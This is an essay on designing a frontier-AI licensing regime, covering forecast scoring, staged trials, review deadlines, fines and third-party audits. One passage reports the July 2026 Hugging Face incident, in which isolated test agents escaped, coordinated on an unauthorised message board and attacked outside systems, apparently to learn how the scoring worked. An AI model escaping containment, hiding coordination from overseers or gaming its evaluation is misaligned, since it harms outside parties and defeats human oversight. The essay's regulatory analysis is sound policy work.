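For a single event, such as a disaster, the licensor needs a probability. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability it believes. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

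Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone will break its filter this month. If it reports 30 percent, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it reports 10 percent, the expected penalty is 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the understatement, 0.2.

A false report raises the developer's expected penalty by the square of the error, which is tiny when the probabilities are small. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and reporting 0.25 percent would save it $50 million in monitoring and paperwork that wouldn't change the risk. The false report raises its expected penalty by 0.0075², or about 0.00006. To outweigh the $50 million, the licensor would have to multiply the score by about $890 billion, and the developer would owe nearly that much after a disaster. The logarithmic score, which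 penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, reduces the bill to about $47 billion, which is still far more than a licensor could collect from a company with $3 billion.

The licensor can't judge such forecasts by their track record either. If each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, 20 independent releases have an 82 percent chance of causing none, compared with 95 percent if the chance per release is 0.25 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent, 20 releases would probably reveal that a low forecast was wrong, but they would also cause two disasters on average. And when the licensor refuses a model because of a high forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was correct.

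Some disasters would also prevent the licensor from collecting the penalty, because they would bankrupt the developer or destroy the institutions that enforce the rules. When forecasting such a disaster, the developer only has to consider what it will pay if the disaster doesn't happen. That Brier penalty is the square of the probability it forecast, so the developer minimizes the penalty by forecasting zero, whatever it believes.

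### Forecasts that can be checked sooner

One way is to score developers' forecasts of frequent events, such as safeguard failures. Suppose any developer that forecasts a filter failure rate above 1 percent has to accept $50 million in extra conditions. The licensor later tests the filter with 1,000 attacks and charges the developer $60 million times the square of its error in percentage points. If the true rate is 2 percent, a developer that forecasts 2 percent still pays an average charge of about $12 million, because test results vary by chance. One that forecasts 1 percent pays about $72 million, so it avoids $50 million in conditions but adds $60 million in charges. With 10,000 attacks, the honest developer's average charge falls to about $1 million.

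A developer with a true rate of 1.5 percent would still gain by forecasting 1 percent, since the half-point error adds only $15 million to its penalty. As in Ofgem's scheme, a small lie costs little under the squared penalty. If testers can measure the failure rate before release, the licensor should base its conditions on the measurement and needn't ask for a forecast. Forecasts are more useful for results that come after the decision, such as how many accounts the developer will have to suspend or how soon outsiders will break the filter.

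These scores cover only part of the path to a disaster. Suppose a developer reports a 50 percent chance that a serious attacker tries to use its model, a 5 percent chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that the attack then becomes a disaster. Multiplied together, these figures imply a 0.25 percent chance of a disaster. The licensor can gather evidence on the first two from customer logs and tests. But if the third is really 40 percent, the chance of a disaster is 1 percent, and the developer could still get a perfect score on everything the licensor can measure.

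Scoring forecasts still has an advantage over liability when developers sincerely underestimate risk. If a company forecasts a failure rate of 1 percent for several filters in a row and tests keep finding 3 percent, the licensor learns of the bias without waiting for a disaster. The licensor can then ask for wider safety margins. But the company may have been unlucky, and a company that expects the licensor to triple its forecasts has a reason to divide them by three first.

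### When the developer controls the result

All of these schemes reward the developer according to a measured outcome, and the developer may control the measurement. Under Weitzman's bonus, a developer that will have 4 incidents earns 18 points if it is honest and 30 if it forecasts none and hides all four. After it submits a forecast, it gains 5 points for hiding an incident above the forecast number and 2 for hiding one within it, so its incentive to hide incidents is strongest when there are more than the licensor expects.

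A developer can underreport incidents without lying outright. It can count an attack on ten customers as one incident, or describe a break-in as a customer's mistake. It can also search less thoroughly for misuse, which saves money and reduces the number of incidents it has to report.

A developer can spend less than it forecast by leaving work undone. If it forecasts $60 million for reviewing suspicious accounts but reviews only half of them, for $30 million, a licensor that lets it keep half of the savings would reward it with $15 million for weakening the safeguard. Ofgem faced the same risk with construction projects and planned to take back money if a company failed to deliver what it had promised. An AI licensor would similarly have to specify how many accounts the developer must review, and how thoroughly.

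Scoring rules for probabilities create a different bad incentive, because they reward accuracy rather than safety. Suppose a developer has forecast an 80 percent chance that someone will break its filter this month. Its Brier penalty is 0.04 if someone does and 0.64 if nobody does, so if nobody has broken the filter by late in the month, the developer gains by leaving a known weakness open. Weitzman's bonus avoids this because an additional incident always lowers the payment. A licensor that uses probability scores should therefore apply them to outcomes the developer can't influence, or keep the payments much smaller than what a safeguard failure would cost the developer.

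The licensor can partly check a developer's incident count by staging attacks from ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. Suppose it stages 20 attacks, and the developer reports 5 of them along with 4 real incidents. If staged and real attacks are equally easy to spot, the developer is reporting about a quarter of attacks, and the true number of real incidents is closer to 16.

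## Should approval come in stages, and what should happen at a deadline?

Sometimes a forecast is wrong because neither the developer nor the licensor can tell how much harm a model will do until people use it. Under staged approval, the licensor permits limited use first and decides on wider use after seeing the results.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a model gives each user $10 of benefit and causes either $4 or $20 of harm per user to other people, with equal probability. The expected harm is $12, so releasing the model to everyone loses $2 per user, while refusing it yields nothing. If a trial reveals the true harm, the licensor can release the model only if the harm is $4. That outcome has a 50% chance and yields $6 per user, so the plan is worth $3 per potential user before the costs of the trial. With 10 million potential users, the total is $30 million.

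One drawback of the trial is delay. If the trial takes up a fifth of the model's commercial life, the plan is worth $2.40 per user. A full release would also reveal the harm. If the licensor could then withdraw the model, a full release would lose an average of $0.40 per user during the first fifth (a fifth of $2) and gain an average of $2.40 during the rest (four-fifths of $3), for a total of $2. The trial is better, but only because the model is expected to do more harm than good at first. If the chance of the $20 harm were below 37.5 percent, the licensor should release the model immediately and learn from its use.

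In the May 2026 version of their economic model, Guerreiro and colleagues derive an approval rule that no other policy outperforms. The regulator first compares expected benefits with expected harm, then either permits release or orders a trial of a set size. If it orders a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to open the market fully or withdraw the AI model. However, the authors measure success by the regulator's own beliefs about harm, so the rule doesn't protect the public from a regulator that is too fearful or too relaxed.

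### Why taxes on harm miss the best outcome

Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others. A tax on actual harm has the same weakness as liability when developers are too optimistic. A developer that thinks the $20 harm has only a one-in-four chance of occurring expects to pay $8 per user in tax, so it releases the model immediately.

The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of $12. This would stop the immediate release, but it could still leave the trial too large. Suppose, for example, that the worse outcome is $60 of harm instead of $20. The chance that a trial reveals the harm is the square root of its number of users in millions, so a trial with 250,000 users would reveal it half the time and one with a million would certainly reveal it. If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator refuses the model.

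The expected harm is now $32, so each trial user costs the public a net $22. The best trial has about 465,000 users and a 68 percent chance of producing an answer. More users would raise that chance, but would do more harm than the extra information is worth.

A developer that puts the chance of the $60 harm at one in four thinks the trial will probably go well. It would choose a trial with the full million users even if it had to pay $32 for each one and later pay for any harm the trial revealed. To get this developer to choose the right trial size, the regulator would have to charge it $43 per trial user, but only $32 if the developer shared the regulator's view of the risk. The regulator can't see what a developer believes, and every developer would claim to share the regulator's view in order to pay less.

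A limit of 465,000 users solves the problem because, without a tax, both developers would want at least that many, so the regulator doesn't need to know what either believes. The policy also works when a company can't pay for all the damage. It doesn't depend on the regulator keeping a promise, since the regulator makes the decision it prefers at each stage.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. A more pessimistic developer might run too small a trial, so the licensor would need to set a minimum size as well. They also assume that everyone sees the results. A developer that can edit the results or choose what to count could mislead the licensor here too. Their trial produces information that neither side had, and is not meant to reveal what a developer already knows. They favour taxes on actual harm when developers know much more than regulators,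 both sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

To set the right trial size, a regulator also needs to know how quickly a trial produces information. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) found that a regulator unsure of that speed should use a limit that changes as results arrive. In practice, that would mean several small steps instead of one trial and one final decision.

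### How the conclusion changed between 2023 and 2026

Earlier versions of the paper reached different conclusions about approval, mainly because they asked what developers would choose to build.

| Version | What the developer chooses | Its beliefs about harm | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | How novel the model is, and when to release it | Same as society's | Full liability; a compulsory trial with limited liability comes close |
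| September 2024 | How novel the model is, and when to release it | May differ from society's | No practical policy is ideal; a trial with approval is second best |
| March 2025 and May 2026 | When to test and release a finished model | Hidden, and never more pessimistic than society's | A trial with approval |

In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found approval insufficient because it leaves developers free to build models that are too risky. Suppose a developer can charge users the full benefit of its model, and can build either a safer model with a benefit of $8 and a harm of $1 per user, or a riskier one with a benefit of $10 and a harm of $9. The licensor would approve either model because each does more good than harm. The developer builds the riskier one because it can charge more for it, and the public gains $1 per user instead of $7. If the developer had to pay for the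 harm, it would earn more from the safer model.

Liability worked in that version even if the developer could pay no more than its revenue, provided a trial came first. In the original example, with harm of $4 or $20, a developer facing this limit expects before any trial to pay $7 per user. That is less than the $10 it earns, so it releases a model that should have been tested. If a trial reveals harm of $20, the developer would have to hand over all its revenue, so it has no reason to sell the model. If the trial reveals harm of $4, the developer pays $4 and keeps $6. After a trial, developers would therefore not need official permission for the final release.

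In the 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues considered a regulator that refuses every model except the kind it wants developers to build. This policy would be ideal if developers believed the regulator would stick to it. But once a developer has built the bolder model, the public gets $1 if the regulator approves it and nothing otherwise, so the developer can expect the regulator to approve it. They concluded that trials with approval would limit the damage but would not get developers to build the right models.

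In Guerreiro and colleagues' March 2025 version, the developer has already designed its model, and the regulator decides only how many people may use it and when. Staged approval then reaches the best outcome. A licensor reviewing a finished model faces this problem, but its rules also influence which models developers train next, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one. Staged approval therefore still needs to be combined with liability, or with a decision before training such as the one *Certified Safe* proposes.

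Trials can justify more ambition in what to build. In a numerical example from 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues found that a planner forced to release immediately would choose an innovation level of 0.16, compared with 10.7 if it could test first. The units have no real-world meaning, but the result applies more broadly because society can attempt something much more ambitious if it can abandon a bad result with little loss.

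### Can the licensor withdraw the model?

Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the later period doesn't count. In that case, the regulator holds no trial and permits a model only if its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm.

This applies when a release cannot be reversed once the model has its first user. But a developer can offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights, and a trial at that stage is worth more than it would be if the licensor could withdraw the model later. In the example with harm of $4 or $20, and with a trial that uses up a fifth of the model's commercial life, the licensor should skip the trial whenever the chance of the $20 harm is below 37.5 percent if release is reversible, but only when it is below about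 11 percent if publication is final.

A trial on the developer's servers would not reveal all the risks of publishing a model's weights. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further, so testers would have to try both before publication.

### Does the harm show up in the trial?

If the trial detects the $20 harm only 60 percent of the time, and the licensor releases the model whenever the trial finds no harm, the plan's value falls from $3 to $1 per user. If the trial detects the harm less than 40 percent of the time, the licensor should refuse the model even when the trial finds no harm.

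In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an AI system's short-run harm can differ from its long-run harm, and some uncertainty remains after the trial. A regulator may therefore withdraw a system even though the trial found only mild harm. This is sensible, but it requires officials to judge how much the trial could have missed.

Rare disasters are the hardest to detect in a trial. Suppose the cyber model has a 20 percent chance of being high-risk, and a trial exposes the public to a tenth of the model's normal lifetime use. A high-risk model would cause a disaster in only about 1 percent of such trials. After an uneventful trial, the chance that the model is high-risk would fall only from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. As with bets and forecasts, the trial has to measure something that happens more often, such as safeguard failures.

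The choice of users also affects what a trial can reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of a trial. It shows that a developer will sometimes limit its own sales to learn about risk, an idea they say many people found implausible when it was first presented. But known partners, like those in the GPT-5.6 preview, are unlikely to behave as criminals would. A trial with them can reveal accidental harm and show how defenders benefit. To learn about misuse, the licensor would also need testers who attack the safeguards.

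The same paper compares its scheme to the "sandboxes" in which financial regulators let firms try products on a limited number of customers. Britain introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. American and German regulators run similar programmes for self-driving cars. These precedents are more relevant to everyday harms than to disasters, because complaints and minor accidents happen often enough for regulators to count them. The paper also likens European AI law to its optimal policy, but the resemblance is weak for frontier models because developers can release them in Europe without waiting for approval.

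### Is the trial safe?

In the model, harm rises with the number of users, so a very small trial is almost harmless. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence against this assumption. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that had no customers. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems.

METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

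A licensor can stop a trial that goes wrong only if somebody notices the problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

In the example with 10 million users, the trial's information was worth $30 million. A 1 percent chance of an escape that causes $3 billion in damage would cancel out that benefit. The licensor should therefore review how a developer isolates and monitors a dangerous model before the developer tests it, not only before the first customers get access.

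The number of customers is a poor measure of how dangerous a trial is. A test with no customers can be more dangerous than a trial with thousands if the agents being tested have hacking tools and a way to reach the internet. Still, one incident doesn't show how often agents escape from tests, and a wide release of the same agents would have exposed more people to them. Refusing to test a model also doesn't make it safe while the developer still holds it.

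### Does waiting teach anything?

In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman said the only way to address AI's risks properly was to "ship product and learn". Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to speed up or slow down adoption, largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time whether or not anyone adopts it, which is a reason to wait. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. A more productive technology is then also more destructive, so a mistake made before the risks are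 known does more damage.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that society learns about AI's harms by using it. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harm, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse course. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

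In the example with harm of $4 or $20, if waiting a year would reveal which it is, the licensor would get all the benefits of a trial without exposing any users, and would lose only a year's sales. If waiting reveals nothing, the licensor will lose those sales and still face the same choice.

Whether a licensor should assume it can learn about a model by waiting, or only through use, depends on the harm. Officials may learn a good deal about cyber risks by waiting, because testers can measure much of a model's hacking ability in isolation and past attacks show how older models were used. They will learn much less about how a new model affects schools before some schools use it.

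Even when learning about an AI system's risks requires using it, limited use may be enough. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary by Gans, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a similar trial, but their model also allows for cases where only a release to the whole population is certain to reveal the harm. This may be true of some effects on elections or the job market, so a trial in one town or company could be misleading.

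### Drugs approved on a promise of further evidence

American drug regulation shows what can go wrong between a first approval and a final one. Since 1992, the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases "accelerated approval" based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Patients can get an effective drug years sooner, but the company can also sell an ineffective one until the trial is finished.

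Of 278 drug applications given accelerated approval, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials when the US health department's inspector general reviewed the programme in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, a few by more than five years. The government's health insurance programmes had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials. Most of the unfinished trials were not yet late, so the programme was not a general failure. But a company that can already sell to the whole market has little reason to finish its trials quickly.

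A bad result doesn't always lead to a quick withdrawal either, even when the regulator has the power to order one. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Regulators may also accept weaker evidence at the second stage. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, yet the FDA converted 29 to regular approval. Some of the other uses may help patients in ways the trials didn't measure. But a licensor that plans to be strict at the second stage should expect pressure from people who have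 come to rely on the product.

Guerreiro and colleagues model a trial that avoids part of this problem by limiting sales. Suppose a developer earns $10 per user, with 500,000 users during the trial and 10 million after approval. It makes $5 million during the trial and could make $100 million afterward, so a developer that expects a good result has a strong reason to finish. A developer that expects a bad result would still prefer to prolong the trial, so permission for the trial should expire on a fixed date unless the developer has submitted the results. Congress moved in this direction in 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

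### What deadlines do to a regulator

A deadline protects developers and their customers from indefinite delay, but it can make officials approve products they haven't finished examining. In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. A drug isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses a date, but the agency has good reason to meet its targets because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

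*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about five and a half times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Drugs approved in those two months also had more than four times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

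FDA staff disputed the analysis. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline even if nobody rushed. That can't easily explain the whole difference, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Its evidence suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions and made it harder for the agency to communicate risks.

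An AI licensor with 30 days would have much less time than the FDA, and would probably face similar pressure at the end. Setting separate dates for a complete file, the testers' report and the decision would help, because a late file would then not use up the time meant for judging it.

### Approval by default or refusal by default?

If the licensor hasn't finished by the deadline, the rules can let the developer go ahead or make it wait. The United States once approved drugs by default. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors in other countries then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress barred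 companies from selling a new drug until the FDA explicitly approved it.

Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market because she decided when an application was complete. If a licensor lacks that power, approval by default rewards developers that answer slowly or send officials too many files to review in time. Suppose one cyber model in five is high-risk. Developers of low-risk models cooperate, and the licensor fails to finish 20 percent of their reviews in time, while developers of high-risk models stall, and it fails to finish 60 percent of theirs. High-risk models then make up 43 percent of the unfinished applications, above the 23 percent at which approval stops being worthwhile. Compared with refusing all the unfinished applications, approving them would cost the public an average of $108 million for every application received. The American AI Security Act would create the same danger,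 because it would let a developer deploy once the NSA's time had run out.

Refusal by default removes the developer's reward for stalling, but it lets the licensor delay with little consequence to itself. In this example, the public would lose $72 million in benefits per application from low-risk models whose reviews were late. An understaffed licensor could block every new model without stating a reason, and a political opponent of the industry could do the same by cutting the licensor's budget. The developer should at least be able to demand a written list of the missing evidence and ask a court to order a decision.

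The licensor would also have to apply the rule consistently. If refusal by default persuades every developer to cooperate, high-risk models will make up only 20 percent of the unfinished applications. Approving an unfinished application would then be worth $60 million on average, so officials would be tempted to make exceptions, and stalling would become profitable again once developers expected them.

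Staged approval makes a less extreme default possible. When a deadline passes, a model could stay at the stage it has already reached, with the same users and safeguards. If the licensor was late, the developer would keep its trial customers but would not gain access to the full market. If the developer was late with its own results, its permission would expire. But for a model that has not passed any stage, this default amounts to refusal, so an overdue first review would still keep a safe model off the market.

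## How much independent checking and punishment do these designs need?

A developer can defeat any of these designs by falsifying the data it relies on (the pass rate that sets a licence's value, the incident count that sets a bonus, or the results of a trial). Whether a developer gains by lying depends on how likely the licensor is to find out and how the licensor then responds.

### The deterrence condition

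Suppose a false report would earn a developer $500 million more than an honest one. For a company that cares about average profit, lying pays unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds that gain. If the licensor catches one false report in four, the penalty must exceed $2 billion (500 ÷ 0.25). If the licensor confiscates the $500 million as part of that penalty, the fine needs to exceed only $1.5 billion.

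| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer keeps its gain | Fine needed if it loses the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 80% | $625 million | $125 million |
| 95% | $526 million | $26 million |

Better detection is usually safer than larger fines. Few companies can pay $5 billion, and investigators make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse one honest developer in 100 and the fine is $2 billion, each honest applicant faces an expected loss of $20 million. A licensor therefore needs a second, more careful investigation before it imposes a large fine.

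### What the current fines would deter

American state fines are far too small to deter developers from lying about safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares three state laws. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With a 25 percent chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $250,000 to the developer. The Illinois attorney general would have to prove nearly 670 violations to reach $2 billion in fines.

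The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a more serious threat. But a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would pay at most $600 million, enough to deter a lie worth up to $150 million. The maximum fine reaches $2 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $67 billion.

The states' laws don't make release depend on an official's approval, so a developer gains less from a false report than it would under licensing. A legislature that added a licence but kept the same fines would make lying much more profitable without making it riskier.

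Illinois also exempts some false statements from the fine. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became SB 315, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to developers, but the licensor then has to rely on the check itself, not the fine, to catch sincere optimism.

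### Can losing the licence fill the gap?

Revoking a licence that a developer obtained by lying is not enough to deter the lie. The developer would not have had the licence if it had been honest, so revocation at most takes away what it gained by lying, and lying is still profitable if it has some chance of getting away with it. The licensor will also tend to discover the lie late. If the developer earns its $500 million evenly over two years and the licensor discovers the lie after one, the developer keeps $250 million.

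The penalty has to include something that the developer would have kept by being honest. Suppose a company makes $3 billion a year from its other models. Suspending the licences for those models for seven months would cost it $1.75 billion, which is more than the $1.5 billion needed when the chance of detection is 25 percent. But the suspension would hurt every customer who relies on the models, including hospitals and banks, so officials would hesitate to impose it. A developer that expects this won't be deterred.

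A ban on new applications might be more believable because existing customers would keep their service. In a race between developers, a year without new releases could cost a company more than any of the fines above. Neither penalty works on a start-up with a single model, because it has no other business to lose, so the licensor has to rely on a deposit or a high chance of detection.

### Why the licensor needn't check everything

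In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied loans in which the lender must pay for an inspection to see how the borrower's business is doing, a problem he called costly state verification. In his model, a good contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender inspects only when the borrower says it can't pay. The lender has no need to inspect a borrower that pays in full, because it is owed the same amount however well the business did. Similarly, a developer has little reason to exaggerate its model's risk, so a licensor can accept reports of high risk and inspect only when a developer reports low risk.

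The regulator may not need to inspect every low-risk report. If the penalty for lying is $2 billion and an inspection catches 80 percent of lies, inspecting more than 31.25 percent of low-risk reports is enough to deter a lie worth $500 million.

The licensor should inspect every low-risk application and sample the claims within each one. Choosing applicants at random for inspection makes sense for tax authorities, which receive millions of returns, but frontier developers together might submit 20 models a year. If a thorough inspection costs $5 million, inspecting 31 percent of the models instead of all 20 would save about $69 million a year, which is very little compared with a $20 billion disaster.

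Suppose a developer submits an application with 200 test results, and the licensor then picks 20 of the tests at random to rerun. If ten results are false, the licensor has a 66 percent chance of catching at least one, but if only one is false, the chance falls to 10 percent. Since a developer may need to falsify only the one or two results that decide the outcome, the licensor should always rerun those tests and draw the random sample from the rest.

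### Which checks find what

The licensor can rerun tests to check whether a reported result is wrong, but it can't tell from reruns whether the developer left a result out. It also needs the logs, which record how often the developer ran each test, and interviews with the people who ran the tests.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of outside audits based on this kind of access. Auditors would compare a company's computing use with its disclosed activities to find training runs it hasn't mentioned. This would work well for finding a large hidden model but poorly for finding a hidden test, since a $100,000 rerun would be too small to notice in a large developer's computing bill. Staff are more likely to know about such a rerun. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as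 financial auditors may.

A licensor that could make only one check should probably test the model with its own questions, because the answers are informative even if every number in the application is false. But the questions lose their value if the developer sees them, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on them, and that auditors add marker text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on them. Secure computing environments could hide the questions from the developer and the model's inner workings from the auditor, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

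The licensor must also confirm that customers get the model it tested. Auditors can check this by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers, and should repeat the comparison after release.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the more polluting ones have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI: the regulator certified auditors, limited them to three years in a row at one factory, and could strike off any that filed false reports. Yet factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

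Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform over two years in 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system as a comparison group. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
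- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the reform than at their other factories. This suggests that the incentives, rather than better auditors, reduced false reporting.

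The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, although a few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of that figure. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed the behaviour of factories that expected a severe penalty and hardly affected the others, as the deterrence condition predicts.

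The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise when it began. They estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but called these figures far from definitive. Over a longer period, factories or auditors might also have found ways to collude with the colleges.

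Pollution audits suit this reform unusually well because two competent teams with the same instruments should get similar readings. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how it scored the same attempts. A licensor would have to set the scoring method first and keep an unchanged copy of the model for the repeat tests. Otherwise, paying auditors for accuracy could reward them for guessing which method the next team would use.

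Assigning AI auditors at random each year could also be wasteful, since an auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client is expensive.

### What an AI audit can catch

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They stress that the cost figures are very uncertain.

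| Level | Length | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
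| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit adds almost nothing to the chance of catching a deliberate lie. If it caught 2 percent of such lies, the penalty in the $500 million example would have to exceed $25 billion to deter lying. Auditors at AAL-2 rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read its internal records, so they could catch a careless liar. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

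A licensor that wants protection against deliberate fraud would need something close to AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that this might be possible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle than money, since $5 million a year is 1 percent of what the lie would earn. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI.

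### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Illinois is the first American state to require audits. From 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict its notes and require it to work on the premises. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

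These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. The audit is also narrower than a licensor's review would be. It checks whether the company followed the law's requirements, including its own safety framework, and a company can fully comply with a framework that is weak.

California's SB 813 leaves audits voluntary. A separate California bill, AB 1405, proposed a registry of auditors in 2025. Such a registry would let the public see who the auditors are, but it would not change who hires them. The six companies in the White House accord are also hiring their own external auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, a company could end the arrangement if it disliked the findings.

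Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than visiting auditors, but their independence depends on who employs them, as it did at Boeing. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government would employ them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developer | Developer | No |
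| White House accord | Developer | Developer | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government | Yes |
| Regulatory market | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Yes |
| Gujarat reform | Random draw | Central fund | Yes |

Financial auditors try to limit their dependence on any one client by tracking its share of their income, usually against a benchmark of 10 or 15 percent. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers, although auditors could also take on other work.

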